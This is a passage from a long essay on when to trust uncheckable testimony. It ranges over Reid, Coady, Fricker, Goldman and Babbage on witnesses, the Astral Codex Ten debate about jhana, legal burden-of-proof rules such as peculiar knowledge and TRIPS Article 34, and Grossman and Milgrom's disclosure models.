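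Private evidence can also justify an insider in keeping a belief that looks doubtful from outside. The theologian Basil Mitchell answered Flew with a story about a partisan in an occupied country. The partisan meets a stranger who impresses him deeply, says he is on the side of the resistance, and asks to be trusted whatever happens. Later the partisan sometimes sees him helping the resistance and sometimes in police uniform, handing patriots over to the enemy. The partisan admits that this counts against the stranger, so his belief is not untestable, but he thinks that what he learned at their meeting outweighs it. His friends, who were not at the meeting, may still reasonably conclude that the stranger is a traitor.

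Claims about past events fall between the dragon and jhana in how easily they can be tested. The biologist J. H. Woodger asked Popper how often scientists must reproduce an effect for it to count as reproducible, and Popper replied that sometimes they need not do so even once. If he said that a family of white ravens lived in the New York zoo, and a visitor arrived after the birds had died, the visitor could still question witnesses and look at documents. Someone checking a lone survivor's account of a shipwreck could do the same, though there may be few documents to find.

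Insiders can still turn a testable claim into an untestable one. Someone who tries to reach jhana and fails may hear that he did not practise hard enough. Popper recommended that psychoanalysts agree beforehand which observations would count as a refutation. Meditation teachers could likewise say that half of all beginners reach jhana on a month's retreat. If 20 beginners then went on such a retreat and none reached it, the figure would almost certainly be wrong, because the chance of that result at a 50% success rate is about one in a million.

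## Whether to trust reports unless there is reason for doubt

People believe a stranger who gives them directions, a nurse who tells them their blood type and a friend who says she slept badly, almost always without checking. Defenders of default trust think this is reasonable because a report deserves belief unless the hearer has a specific reason to doubt it. This puts the burden of proof on the doubter.

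### Arguments for default trust

Hume thought that people trust even ordinary reports only because they have observed "the usual conformity of facts to the reports of witnesses". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* recounts the reply his contemporary Thomas Reid made in 1764. Reid observed that small children believe almost anything and learn from experience to be careful. If trust came from experience, it would be weakest in small children and would grow as they saw more reports confirmed. He concluded that trust is a "gift of Nature", much like the tendency to believe one's own eyes, though believing a witness means relying on the witness's authority, and believing one's senses requires no authority.

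Reid's remark explains how people come to trust one another but not whether they should, since small children also trust what they are told about Father Christmas. The Australian philosopher C. A. J. Coady offered a stronger argument in 1992. Suppose a man decides to trust nobody until he has confirmed that people usually tell the truth. He would have to compare a fair sample of what he has heard, including history, medicine and biology, with facts he has observed for himself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, Coady thought that nobody has the time or the means to do this. The man cannot delegate the checking either. If he asks Bill whether Alice was right, he needs to know whether Bill is reliable, and asking Carly about Bill raises the same problem. He cannot even check his own date of birth without relying on his parents or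 a certificate that somebody else filled in.

Coady also imagined Martians whose statements bore no relation to the facts. He argued that explorers could never learn their language, because people learn what a word means partly by noticing when others use it. If a community can talk at all, many of its reports must therefore be true. The argument works best for words such as "rain" and "tree", whose use anyone can check against what they see. It gives least support to the claims that outsiders are least able to check, because a language could survive a good deal of lying about secret files or private pleasures.

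In 1993, the philosopher Tyler Burge defended a more general rule, the Acceptance Principle, under which people may accept a statement that they understand and that someone else presents as true, unless they have stronger reasons not to. He argued roughly that an intelligible message is a sign of a rational source, and that rational sources tend towards the truth. He did not think that this entitlement came from experience of how honest people are.

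The philosopher of religion Richard Swinburne used two principles to argue from reports of religious experience to the existence of God. His principle of credulity is that if it seems to a person that something is present, it probably is. His principle of testimony is that other people's experiences are probably as they report them. Both hold unless there are special considerations, such as evidence that the person was drugged, that she has often been wrong in similar circumstances, or that the thing was very probably not there. If a woman says she heard God's voice, an outsider can use the principle of testimony to conclude that she probably seemed to hear it, and then the principle of credulity to conclude that she probably did hear it.

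Someone can accept the principle of testimony and still doubt the principle of credulity. Members of different religions report experiences of beings that cannot all exist as described, so many of them must have misinterpreted their experiences, even if they all describe their feelings accurately. Accepting Nick Cammarata's claim about jhana requires only the principle of testimony.

### Whether each speaker must earn trust

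Hume's successors call themselves reductionists because they think our reasons for believing a report reduce to observation, memory and inference. Coady's argument is a serious problem for reductionists who require evidence that people in general tell the truth. The British philosopher Elizabeth Fricker thinks they set themselves the wrong task, because testimony varies in kind and in how often it is wrong. Most people are very reliable about which music they like, but some of them are unreliable about politics.

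Fricker requires evidence only about this speaker, on this subject and this occasion, which takes much less checking. If a friend says he has a new puppy, the hearer may remember that he has said such things before and that each time she saw a dog at his house. She doesn't need anyone else's word for this, so she avoids the circle of Alice, Bill and Carly.

Fricker's critics answer that her rule is still too demanding. A three-year-old has not checked enough of what her parents say to have good evidence that they are reliable, yet she seems entitled to believe them. A traveller newly arrived in a foreign city knows nothing about the man who tells him that his hotel is three blocks away. Fricker exempts children while they are learning how the world works. The philosopher Tim Kenyon replies that the traveller can draw on the setting even though he does not know the man. For example, people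 who live in a city usually know its streets and have little to gain by misdirecting a tourist.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, suggested that even small children have more evidence for trusting speakers than Coady allowed. A child's first conversations are mostly about things in plain view, such as a furry cat or a toy under the piano. She can see the cat and can see that the speaker sees it too. By the time she hears about things she cannot see, she has had long experience of people who talk about what they know. Goldman did not press the point, and he noted a possible reply. Babies may be able to work out what words mean only by assuming that speakers are talking about things in view, in which case they have not discovered from experience that speakers do this.

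If Goldman is right, ordinary trust rests on a good deal of evidence that people collect as children without noticing. But nearly all of that evidence comes from statements they could check, so it shows much less about what people say when nobody can check.

### The charge of gullibility

Fricker, whose best-known paper on the subject is "Against Gullibility", complained that default trust permits people to believe things they plainly ought not to, such as the word of an anonymous blogger about whom they know nothing good or bad. The American philosopher Jennifer Lackey imagined a man who sees aliens drop a notebook on his way home. It is written in what appears to be English and describes how hungry tigers ate some of their friends. The man has no specific reason to doubt the notebook, but Lackey thinks it would still be irrational for him to believe it, because he has no reason to think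 that the aliens write English, or that they are sincere and not joking.

Some defenders of default trust disagree and say that the reader of the notebook may believe it. The philosopher Christopher Green supports them with a comparison to eyesight. Someone who suddenly finds himself in an unfamiliar room might look through what seems to be a window but could be a television screen showing a magnified picture of something far away. Green asks why the reader should need more to believe the notebook, if this person may believe his eyes without first ruling out a screen. But a person in a place that strange probably should hesitate, so the comparison could equally be a reason to demand more before trusting eyesight.

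Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson give a better reply, pointing out that default trust can include a duty to watch for signs of unreliability. On this version, noticing no reason for doubt supports trusting a report only if the hearer would have noticed one if there were one. Fricker replied, but by then the two sides were close enough that the remaining dispute may be largely about what to call the position.

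Some psychological research suggests that people are poor at telling when a particular statement is false, although other researchers dispute this. If the research is right, it is a problem for Fricker, who holds that hearers need good grounds for trusting each speaker, and for Goldberg and Henderson, who hold that hearers have a duty to watch for signs of trouble.

Trusting reports unless there is a specific reason for doubt is a sensible policy where errors tend to come to light, as they do when someone lies about the time of a train. The policy has much less to recommend it for claims that outsiders cannot check, because the usual reasons for doubt would be missing even if the claims were false. A man can exaggerate a private pleasure for forty years without anyone discovering a specific reason to doubt him. This isn't an argument for disbelieving him, but a clean record on such matters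 is hardly evidence of honesty.

Goldman thinks that hearers have to look at the particular speaker, whichever general theory is correct. He imagines someone resting in a parked car with his eyes closed, who hears a person nearby describing the make and colour of each passing car. The listener has some reason to believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. Default trust also doesn't help when two speakers contradict each other, because the hearer cannot believe both.

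### How a novice can judge an expert

*Experts* concerns people who have to choose between two authorities without understanding the subject. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence they might use: the arguments each expert gives, the agreement of other experts, formal qualifications, signs of bias, and past success.

A novice usually cannot judge the arguments directly, though Goldman thinks he can notice whether one expert keeps answering the other's points while her own go unanswered. Even this test can mislead, since a practised debater or a coached witness can look better informed than he is. Bias is often easier to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may choose to study their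 more promising drugs, which would account for part of the gap. But a novice who knew only who sponsored each report would still have good reason to treat the companies' favourable reports as weaker evidence.

Goldman thinks that an expert's past success may be a novice's best guide to whether to trust her. A novice who cannot judge her present answers might seem unable to judge her earlier ones, but Goldman replies that outsiders can sometimes check a statement later that they could not check when it was made. His example is a prediction that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether this was true, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day will be able to see for themselves. If someone makes many such predictions and they keep coming true, a novice can infer that she has knowledge or a method that he lacks. He can then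 give some credence to her other statements in the same field, including those he will never be able to check.

The same method works for insiders. The sceptic who distrusted accounts of spiritual experiences from people who embellished other stories was using the statements he could check to judge the ones he could not.

Trusting someone's uncheckable claims because their checkable ones were right can fail for at least two reasons. The good record may be due to luck. If 1,024 people each guess the results of ten coin tosses, on average one of them will get all ten right, and a novice who hears only about that person may think they can predict coin tosses. The record may also reflect a different skill from the one the uncheckable claims require. A man with an excellent memory for dates, for example, may still be bad at describing his feelings.

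Motive is the most serious problem with using a speaker's record to judge his private claims. If one man is always honest and another lies only when nobody can find out, an outsider who checks a hundred statements by each will find them all true. This result has a likelihood ratio of 1 between the two kinds of character, so it does not help the outsider tell them apart. The statements most worth checking are therefore those that the speaker did not expect anyone to check, such as a remark in an old diary that a photograph later confirms.

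Cammarata's bliss also has no equivalent of the day of the eclipse. Outsiders can learn whether he is careful and honest about other things, and perhaps whether his brain does something unusual, but they have never checked a report of bliss against the bliss itself.

### What several witnesses add

An outsider who cannot check one witness can look for more witnesses. Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed early computing machines, thought this was enough to answer Hume. In *On Hume's Argument against Miracles*, he accepted Hume's maxim that testimony establishes a miracle only if its falsehood would be more improbable than the miracle, but denied Hume's further claim that no number of witnesses could meet that standard.

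Suppose that the odds against an event are a trillion to one. Seven people say that it happened, and each of them is 99 times likelier to say so if it did happen than if it did not. If they are independent of one another, their likelihood ratios multiply:

**99 × 99 × 99 × 99 × 99 × 99 × 99 ≈ 93 trillion**

The odds go from a trillion to one against the event to about 93 to 1 in favour of it, a probability of nearly 99%. Six such witnesses would leave the event slightly less likely than not, because their combined likelihood ratio is only about 941 billion. Even if each witness were only 10% more likely to report the event when it had happened than when it had not, 290 of them would make it more likely than not.

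Babbage's example used witnesses who are right 99 times in 100. Two of them will agree in error once in 10,000 statements, and six will once in a trillion. He put the odds against a dead man returning to life at 200 billion to one, based only on experience of people who had stayed dead. By these figures, six witnesses agreeing on a falsehood was five times as improbable as the miracle.

In a technical note to the chapter, which Victorian Web reproduces, Babbage assumed that a trillion people had died without returning. He found that 25 witnesses would be enough if each told one falsehood for every ten truths, and 13 if each told one for every hundred. These numbers are larger than seven mainly because he wanted the probability that all the witnesses were wrong to be smaller than the original probability of the miracle. Their testimony had to overcome odds of a trillion to one against the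 miracle and then produce equally long odds in its favor, a combined ratio of a trillion trillion. Making the miracle merely more likely than not would take 13 of the less reliable witnesses or seven of the better ones. Swinburne, in a review quoted on the blog exapologist (2011), credits Babbage with the result that eleven witnesses who tell the truth 99 times in 100 are enough, which is also more than are needed to make the miracle more likely than not.

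Babbage's mathematics is correct, and it refutes the claim that no amount of testimony could establish a miracle. But it assumes that each witness goes wrong independently of the others. He excluded collusion at the start and admitted that nobody had yet collected enough facts to calculate how likely collusion was.

### Errors that witnesses share

Suppose there is a small chance that the event did not happen but something made all the witnesses report it, such as a story they agreed on or a trick they all saw. To keep the figures simple, suppose also that they would all certainly report the event if it had happened. The prior odds are still a trillion to one against.

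| Chance of an error that affects everyone | Odds after 7 witnesses | Odds after 70 witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93 to 1 in favour | more than 10¹²⁷ to 1 in favour |
| 1 in a trillion | about even | about even |
| 1 in a billion | 1,000 to 1 against | 1,000 to 1 against |
| 1 in a million | a million to 1 against | a million to 1 against |

As with the forged driving licences, more evidence of the same kind cannot raise the likelihood ratio above a limit, which here is one divided by the chance of a shared error. To believe the event on their word, an outsider would have to be sure that this chance was below one in a trillion, which nobody could know about any group of people.

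In *Hume and the Independent Witnesses* (2015), the philosopher Arif Ahmed shows how hard such errors are to exclude. He imagines a large stage surrounded by sealed cells, each holding a sensible, honest and sceptical witness who has never had any contact with the others. A self-proclaimed prophet has announced a miracle, and every witness writes down that a man weighing about 150 pounds walked across the surface of a tank of water. The witnesses could not have colluded or influenced one another, but they were all watching the same stage, and a good illusion would have fooled them all.

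Philosophical Disquisitions' *Hume, Miracles and the Many Witnesses Objection* (2018) explains the argument from the performer's side. A performer who knows he used a trick and reads a report from one fooled witness will expect the next witness to have been fooled too. So the reports are not independent even when the witnesses are. Each report supports the hypothesis of a good trick just as much as it supports a miracle, so an outsider who initially thought a trick was 100 million times more likely should still think so after reading every report. The reports do rule out the possibility that one witness was daydreaming.

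Witnesses of a different kind could help. People who had built the stage, or who stood underneath the tank, might have detected a trick that deceived the audience. Lawyers know from forensic evidence that repeating the same kind of test may not help. If a suspect cut his hand at the scene the day before the crime, the case against him is no stronger because ten laboratories all find that the blood there is his.

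In real cases, there are often fewer witnesses than there seem to be. St Paul wrote that more than 500 people had seen the risen Jesus, but this is one man's report, and nobody has reports from the 500 themselves. People who did see something may also adjust their memories to match what others say they saw.

Goldman worked out what such dependence does to the arithmetic. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. If X is the guru and Y is a follower, then

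**ratio for both = ratio for X × P(Y agrees, given X, if true) ÷ P(Y agrees, given X, if false)**

A blind follower agrees with the guru whether the guru is right or wrong, so the last two probabilities are both 1 and his agreement adds no evidence. The same is true if he follows the guru only 40% of the time, provided that the rate is the same whether the guru is right or wrong. A follower who thinks for himself adds some evidence. If he would agree with a true statement 90% of the time and with a false one 60% of the time, his agreement multiplies the odds that the statement is true by 1.5.

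Goldman uses this to reject simple head-counting among experts. A small group whose members reached their views separately can outweigh a large one whose members all learned theirs from the same teacher. Meditators are only partly independent witnesses. Many learned from books or teachers what to expect, but some report something else, such as the commenter who found jhana only "kinda nice". This disagreement suggests that they are not merely repeating what they learned. Bliss in meditation is also far less improbable than a trillion-to-one event, so an outsider can tolerate a much larger chance of shared error than Babbage could.

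### The argument over jhana

Scott Alexander supported the jhana claims partly by saying that thousands of people made them. The blogger Resident Contrarian objected that the number of people making a claim proves little, and Alexander answered him on Astral Codex Ten in November 2022.

Resident Contrarian pointed to two groups that he thought were larger than the group claiming extraordinary bliss. One was people on TikTok who say they have several personalities, and the other was "spoonies", mostly young women who say they have illnesses that doctors cannot diagnose. He accepted that some of them were genuine but thought most were not. He also cited neurologists who had seen a sharp rise in tics among teenage girls. Many of the girls at one Chicago clinic blurted out the word "beans", a tic they had apparently picked up from a popular British TikToker. He concluded that Alexander's standard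 would require people to believe any claim they could not disprove, as long as a few thousand others made it.

He also wanted listeners to be able to remain unconvinced, and say so, without others taking it as an accusation of lying or a sign of contempt.

Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten that people should believe the spoonies too. He made what he called a made-up guess that 20% have a known disease that doctors have missed, 30% have a disease that medicine has not yet identified, 45% have psychosomatic symptoms, and 5% are faking. Psychosomatic pain hurts as much as any other pain, so on these figures 95% are truthfully reporting what they feel. Doctors accused one of his patients of inventing symptoms until one doctor found a tumour the size of a tennis ball.

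More generally, Alexander argued that denying other people's unusual experiences has tended to be a mistake. Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist, met people without visual imagination who thought that talk of a "mind's eye" was only a figure of speech. Scientists once suspected that people who see numbers in colour were seeking attention. Alexander, who describes his sex drive as very low, believed until his mid-twenties that other people were exaggerating theirs. He reasoned that if each new case makes him a little more inclined to believe such reports, he should expect more cases and be more inclined to believe from the start, though he warned against taking this too far.

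The list of vindicated claimants is less convincing than it looks. A doubter who is wrong about someone's inner state may eventually learn this from an experiment or from his own experience, but hardly anything could expose a claimant who invented one. In most settled disputes, therefore, the claimant will have been right, even if invention is common.

Alexander and Resident Contrarian disagree less than their tone suggests. Alexander said he was defending a high prior that people are telling the truth, not a social rule that they must be believed, so he did not object to polite doubt. They also sometimes had different claims in mind. Resident Contrarian thought it absurd that he might have to believe Wiccans who practise astral projection, in which the soul supposedly leaves the body. Alexander said he did believe them, but he meant that they had an experience resembling a lucid dream. A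 reader of Astral Codex Ten complained that this replaced their claim with a more modest one. An outsider can consistently accept that they had the experience and deny that their souls left their bodies.

Their underlying disagreement is about how often people report a strange inner state that they have not had. Suppose both men thought there was a 10% chance that Cammarata's bliss was as he described it, and that someone who had felt it would report it half the time. If only one person in 100 would make the same report without having felt it, the likelihood ratio is 50 and the claim becomes about 85% likely. If one in four would, the ratio is 2 and the claim is only about 18% likely. Alexander's guess that few spoonies are faking suggests something like the lower rate of false reports, and Resident Contrarian's examples suggest something like the higher one, but neither man had measured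 the rate.

Resident Contrarian thought he could judge partly by instinct whether such reports were honest. People catch a ball without knowing any physics, he said, and they can often tell that someone is lying without being able to explain how. Alexander replied that this was itself a claim to a mysterious mental ability, supported only by Resident Contrarian's word. But others can check this claim. Goldman's method would be to show him recordings of people, some lying and some not, after someone else had established which were which, and count how often he was right. If he did well, readers would have some reason to trust his judgement of meditators.

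Even perfect lie detection would not be enough, because some people are sincerely mistaken. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander repeated the writer Sam Harris's story about a woman who believed she was enlightened. She told a Tibetan master that she had not had a thought for over a week. He asked her to sit with the group and tell them when the next one came. Within about half a minute she realised that she had been thinking all along, mostly about how free of thought she was. She had not been lying, and the master exposed her mistake by giving her something to watch for in her own mind.

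## Making the party that holds the evidence produce it

Scott Alexander and Resident Contrarian had to argue about whether to take Nick Cammarata's word because neither had better evidence. In many other disputes, one side has a file, a licence or a factory logbook that would settle the matter. Lawyers often hold that the side that can easily produce such evidence should then bear the burden of proof, even if the other side made the claim.

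### The devil's proof

Lawyers call a demand for impossible proof a *probatio diabolica*, or devil's proof, because nobody could prove that the devil does not exist. A patent holder can face a similar difficulty. If a company has patented a way of making a drug and a rival starts selling an identical drug, the company would normally have to prove that the rival used its process. But the drug may be the same however it was made, and the company cannot walk into the rival's factory to look.

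A legal system can respond by making the rival prove that it used another process. Or it can keep the burden of proof on the company but let the company demand the rival's records, which makes the burden possible to meet.

### Facts that only one side knows

American courts have a rule about facts that are "peculiarly within the knowledge" of one party. The US Supreme Court applied it in 1903 in *United States v. Denver & Rio Grande Railroad*. Congress had allowed the railway to take timber from public land beside its line only to build and repair the railway and its telegraph. A lumber company acting for the railway cut 2.1 million feet of lumber, and the government sued for its value. Neither side offered evidence about what the wood was for, and the trial judge told the jury to find for the railway.

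The Supreme Court reversed this. Justice Brown reasoned that the government could hardly prove that the wood was not for building or repairs, whereas the railway could easily prove that it was. When one side necessarily has full proof of a fact and the other has none, the side with the proof has to produce it. If that side does not produce the proof, he wrote, "we must presume it does not exist". He compared the railway to a man prosecuted for selling liquor without a licence. The prosecutor would find it very hard to show that the man has no licence, but the man can settle the question by producing one.

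Brown did not extend the rule to cases where both sides can get the evidence equally easily. He also separated the duty to produce evidence from the duty to persuade. The railway had to offer some evidence about the timber, but if it did, the government would still have to prove its case on the evidence as a whole.

The rule works less well when a party knows a fact but cannot show it to anyone else. In *Hosiery Co. v. Express Co.*, a 1922 North Carolina case (text from the Caselaw Access Project), an express company had delivered a sealed bag to a hosiery company. Both agreed that the silver coin had arrived, but they disputed whether the banknotes had. Nobody from the express company was there when the hosiery company opened the bag. The court therefore held that the contents were peculiarly within the hosiery company's knowledge, and that the trial judge had been wrong to put the burden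 on the express company. It quoted the legal writer Best, who defended the rule by arguing that whoever holds the evidence can end the dispute by producing it. But if the notes were missing, the hosiery company had nothing to produce except its own staff's word.

Courts do not shift the burden of proof to a party that knows no more than its opponent. In a shipping case reported by the Wisconsin Law Journal (2015), a US appeals court refused to shift the burden to a company called Plano because Plano had no information about the disputed fact.

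The Supreme Court also declined to apply the rule in *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005). The parents of Brian Schaffer, a disabled boy in Maryland, said the school district had not offered him a suitable education plan. The hearing officer found the evidence exactly balanced, so the result depended on who had the burden of proof. Justice Breyer remarked, as Leggatt does, that such ties should be very rare, and noted that the hearing had included ten witnesses and more than 50 exhibits.

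In *Schaffer v. Weast*, the parents argued that the school district knew far more than they did, but the Court left the burden of proof on them by six votes to two. According to vLex, the Court thought the law already gave parents a realistic chance to get the evidence and an expert to match the government's. Wrightslaw, a website on special education law, quotes the passage about the expert. The law requires the school to make its materials available and gives parents who disagree with its evaluation the right to an independent one at public expense.

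Justice Ginsburg dissented. She thought the district still had better information and more expertise, and that a district short of money would prefer cheap plans unless it had to defend them. She pointed out that the district had offered Brian a suitable plan only after a lower court put the burden on it. This is a single case, but it suggests that the burden of proof can change how people behave before any dispute begins. That gives courts a reason, unrelated to how probable either side's claim is, to place the burden on the party with access to the evidence.

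### Process patents

TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, requires members to allow the burden of proof to shift to the defendant in disputes over patented processes. Under Article 34, a court must be able to order a defendant to prove that it made an identical product by a different process. Each country must also presume that the defendant used the patented process, unless the defendant proves otherwise, in at least one of two situations: when the product is new, or when the defendant very probably used the process and the patent holder has made reasonable efforts to find out which process was used but failed.

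These conditions concern how likely copying is, as well as who has access to the evidence. If nobody could make a drug until the patent holder found a way, the patented process may be the only one known, so an identical drug is fairly strong evidence that its maker copied the process. The same would not be true of aspirin, which people already knew how to make.

The Chinese case *Eli Lilly v. Watson*, summarised by the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), shows how the reversed burden works. Lilly had patented a process for making the antipsychotic olanzapine, and in 2013 it sued Watson Pharmaceuticals (Changzhou) for about 151 million yuan. Both sides accepted that olanzapine had been a new product, so Watson had to prove that it used a different process.

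Watson had described its process in a document for the drug regulator, but in an earlier case an expert had concluded that nobody could make olanzapine by following it. Watson replied that it had left out some ingredients because they were trade secrets. Osha Attorneys, a law firm, reports that the Jiangsu High Court found the process in the document unworkable and presumed that Watson had infringed the patent, since Watson had no other proof. The court ordered Watson to pay 3.5 million yuan.

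China's Supreme People's Court reversed the decision after looking at more of the evidence. Inspectors had visited the factory in 2009, taken samples from three batches and confirmed that Watson was following a process it had filed in 2008. Lilly's expert accepted that this process worked. An application from October 1999, almost 14 years before the lawsuit, described the same chemical route. Watson's process attached a protective chemical group and later removed it, which added steps and reduced the yield, so the court found that it was not equivalent to Lilly's.

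The presumption had therefore led the lower court to the wrong answer. Watson could correct it because a regulator had kept years of records, but a smaller firm with a poorer archive might have used the same process and lost.

### How silence comes to signal the worst

A court can order someone to produce a document, but most outsiders can only ask for it. If they are refused, they may still make an adverse inference, that is, conclude that the evidence would have hurt the party that withheld it. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked out when buyers should reason this way about sellers.

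Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines someone selling a box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in it. He may say as little as he likes, but he may not lie, because the buyer can count the apples afterwards. If he says there are at least six, the buyer should conclude there are exactly six, since a seller with seven apples would have said at least seven. If he says nothing, the buyer should conclude the box is empty.

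The reason is easier to see if buyers become suspicious gradually. Suppose 101 sellers each have a product, with one product at each quality level from 0 to 100. A buyer will pay a dollar for each point of quality, and sellers can prove their quality for free. Buyers pay a silent seller the average value of all silent sellers' products, and they lower this price as sellers come forward with proof.

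| Round | Sellers still silent | Price a silent seller gets | Sellers who now prove their quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 100 | $50 | 51 to 100 |
| 2 | 0 to 50 | $25 | 26 to 50 |
| 3 | 0 to 25 | $12.50 | 13 to 25 |
| 4 | 0 to 12 | $6 | 7 to 12 |
| 5 | 0 to 6 | $3 | 4 to 6 |
| 6 | 0 to 3 | $1.50 | 2 and 3 |
| 7 | 0 and 1 | $0.50 | 1 |

The seller with a quality of 40 stays silent in the first round because buyers pay him $50. Once the better sellers have shown their proof, he would get only $25 by staying silent, so he shows his too. After seven rounds only the seller with a quality of 0 is silent, so buyers know his quality.

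Grossman's main point is that this also works when there is only one seller. The buyer can go through the rounds in his head, asking which sellers would have kept quiet, and the seller knows that he will. Grossman assumed a seller who had no reputation to protect and would never meet the buyer again. In such a market, a law against lying would be enough to make sellers disclose the truth, without a law requiring them to.

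Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who may conceal any of his data but not misreport it. At equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour, buyers assume anything he withholds is unfavourable, so he withholds nothing that matters. Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time to look at only some of the data. If the salesman has 20 test results and can show only three, he shows the best three, and the buyer should assume the other 17 are no better than the worst of those. A reader who sees three selected pages from a closed archive could reason the same way.

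### What the argument requires

Proof must exist, the insider must be able to provide it without much burden, and outsiders must know that the insider has it. Small departures from these conditions make a large difference.

If each seller in the example had to pay $10 to prove his quality, the process would stop early. A seller with a quality of 20 could prove it and get $20, but after paying for the proof he would keep only $10, which is what buyers would pay a silent seller by then. Sellers at 20 and below would therefore stay silent, and buyers would expect silent sellers to have an average quality of 10. If proof cost $50, not even the best seller would gain by giving it, so buyers would learn nothing from silence.

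Doubt about whether the proof exists has a larger effect. Suppose some sellers have lost their proof for reasons unrelated to quality, and buyers cannot tell who they are. Sellers with poor products and good records can now stay silent and pass for sellers whose records have gone. If s is the share of sellers with no proof, and sellers are spread evenly between 0 and 100, then

**price of a silent seller's product = 100 × √s ÷ (1 + √s)**

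| Share of sellers with no proof | Price of a silent seller's product |
|---|---|
| None | $0 |
| 1 in 100 | about $9 |
| 1 in 10 | about $24 |
| Half | about $41 |
| All | $50 |

If only one seller in 100 has lost his proof, about nine in ten silent sellers are hiding something, yet their products are worth $9 on average rather than zero. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a similar case, in which a seller's test of his product is occasionally inconclusive. A seller who learns that his product is poor says nothing, and the buyer cannot tell him from one whose test was inconclusive.

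Milgrom's model assumes that buyers can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which he called an extreme assumption. The model also assumes that buyers reason as carefully as he does, but in experiments they are often less suspicious of silence than the theory predicts.

### Closed records and inner states

Closed records often meet these conditions well enough. Suppose a drug company says that an unpublished trial showed its product to be safe. It has the data, it could easily send them to other researchers, and everyone knows that it has them. If it refuses and gives no reason, an outsider can reasonably conclude that the results are less favourable than it says. When a government appeals to secret files, releasing them might expose an informant, so its silence is weaker evidence against it.

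Inner states belong in the last row of the table, where nobody has proof and silence leaves the price at the average. Grossman limited his argument to facts that a third party could check, and gave "make the buyer happy" as an example of a claim about a product that a third party could not easily check. Cammarata could not show anyone his bliss whether his account was true or false, so his failure to show it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds where his report had put them.

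Best justified the peculiar-knowledge rule on the ground that the insider can end the dispute by producing the evidence. Cammarata can only repeat what he said, as the hosiery company could only say that the notes were not in the bag. A literal reading of the rule would still put the burden on him, since nobody knows better what he felt, but asking for more than his word would be demanding a devil's proof.

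Someone in this position can sometimes offer an observable consequence. Grossman pointed out that buyers cannot easily check how well a car was built, but they can see whether it breaks down. A seller can therefore guarantee against breakdowns, and buyers should be wary if he offers less than a full guarantee. Cammarata said that his bliss came on demand, so he could offer to enter jhana in a brain scanner whenever a researcher gave the signal. If the researcher made this easy and he still refused, that would be some evidence against him. If he agreed and the scan changed promptly, as it did for the meditator Hagerty and colleagues studied, this would support his claim to control the state but would not show how good it felt.

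### Innocent reasons for silence

People withhold evidence for many reasons other than guilt, including privacy. Peppet (2011), in *Unraveling Privacy*, describes a driver, Tom Goodwin, whose insurer tracked his driving through a small monitor in his car. Careful drivers could save up to 25% on their premiums. Peppet feared that insurers would come to treat any driver who refused a monitor as a bad one. By the argument about the apples, they would often be right, but drivers who refused simply because they disliked being monitored would also pay higher premiums.

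Most privacy law aims to give people control over their own information, but Peppet argues that this would not protect them, because they can be pressured to disclose it. He quotes an executive whose company was installing iris scanners across León, Mexico, and who expected everyone to join eventually. "Opting out actually puts more of a flag on you," the executive said. Peppet considers three kinds of legal limit: "don't ask" rules for people who want the information, "don't tell" rules for people who have it, and "don't use" rules for people who would act on it. Each deliberately gives up some accuracy. An insurer that obeys a "don't use" rule, for example, may have to ignore good evidence that a driver is dangerous.

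Protecting trade secrets is another innocent reason for withholding evidence. Article 34 requires courts to consider defendants' legitimate interest in protecting their manufacturing and business secrets. Otherwise a company could sue a rival over a weak suspicion just to learn how the rival made its product.

The right to silence conflicts more directly with adverse inference. Brown said that if his timber case had been a criminal one, the government would have had to prove to the jury beyond reasonable doubt that the wood was not for the railway. In 1965 the Supreme Court went further and barred prosecutors from telling juries to treat a defendant's refusal to testify as evidence of guilt. Silence may be some evidence, since innocent people usually want to clear themselves, but a frightened or confused defendant may make a bad witness even if he is innocent, and innocent people often have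 no proof to offer, as Senator McCarthy's targets found.

Records can also be missing for innocent reasons. Companies throw away old files, archives burn, and officials fail to write things down, as Iraq's did when they destroyed weapons and later could not document it. As the table shows, even a small chance of this should keep an outsider from assuming the worst. TRIPS makes some allowance for it. Under Article 43, countries may let courts decide a case on the evidence they have if one side refuses access "voluntarily and without good reason", and a firm whose records burned has not refused anything. But a separate clause covers a party that merely fails to provide the information within a reasonable time.

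### Proving a fact without publishing it

An insider with a good reason for secrecy can sometimes let a few people see the evidence and report what they found. In the olanzapine case, the Jiangsu court examined Watson's production records in a session closed to the public, but Lilly could question the records. Lilly was Watson's competitor and may have been the party Watson most wanted to keep the records from. TRIPS lets courts attach conditions that protect confidential information when they order a party to produce it, so a court could show the records only to an expert who promised to keep them secret.

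The inspectors who visited Watson's factory gave stronger evidence, because they saw the process itself and had no stake in the lawsuit. When independent inspectors or auditors report on records that outsiders cannot read, outsiders still have to trust the report, but it comes from someone with less reason to lie. Outsiders need to know who chose the auditor, who paid, and whether the auditor saw all the records or only a selection. An auditor who sees only the pages the company picked is in the same position as Milgrom's buyer with three test results.

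Insiders can also commit themselves before they know what they will need to prove. Watson's best evidence included the 1999 application, which nobody could have written to win a lawsuit that began in 2013. Insiders can even keep the contents of such a record secret at the time. In 1610 Galileo sent other astronomers a scrambled sentence announcing what he had seen beside Saturn. This kept the discovery from his rivals but let him prove later that he had made it first. Johannes Kepler tried to unscramble the sentence and thought it was about moons of Mars. His mistake shows a weakness of the method, since a dishonest author could have chosen among several readings afterwards.

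Modern cryptography removes that weakness. A computer can turn any document into a short string of characters called a hash. If the document is long and unpredictable, its hash reveals nothing useful about it. Finding another document with the same hash is practically impossible. Someone can therefore publish the hash today and release the document in ten years, and anyone can confirm that it hasn't changed.

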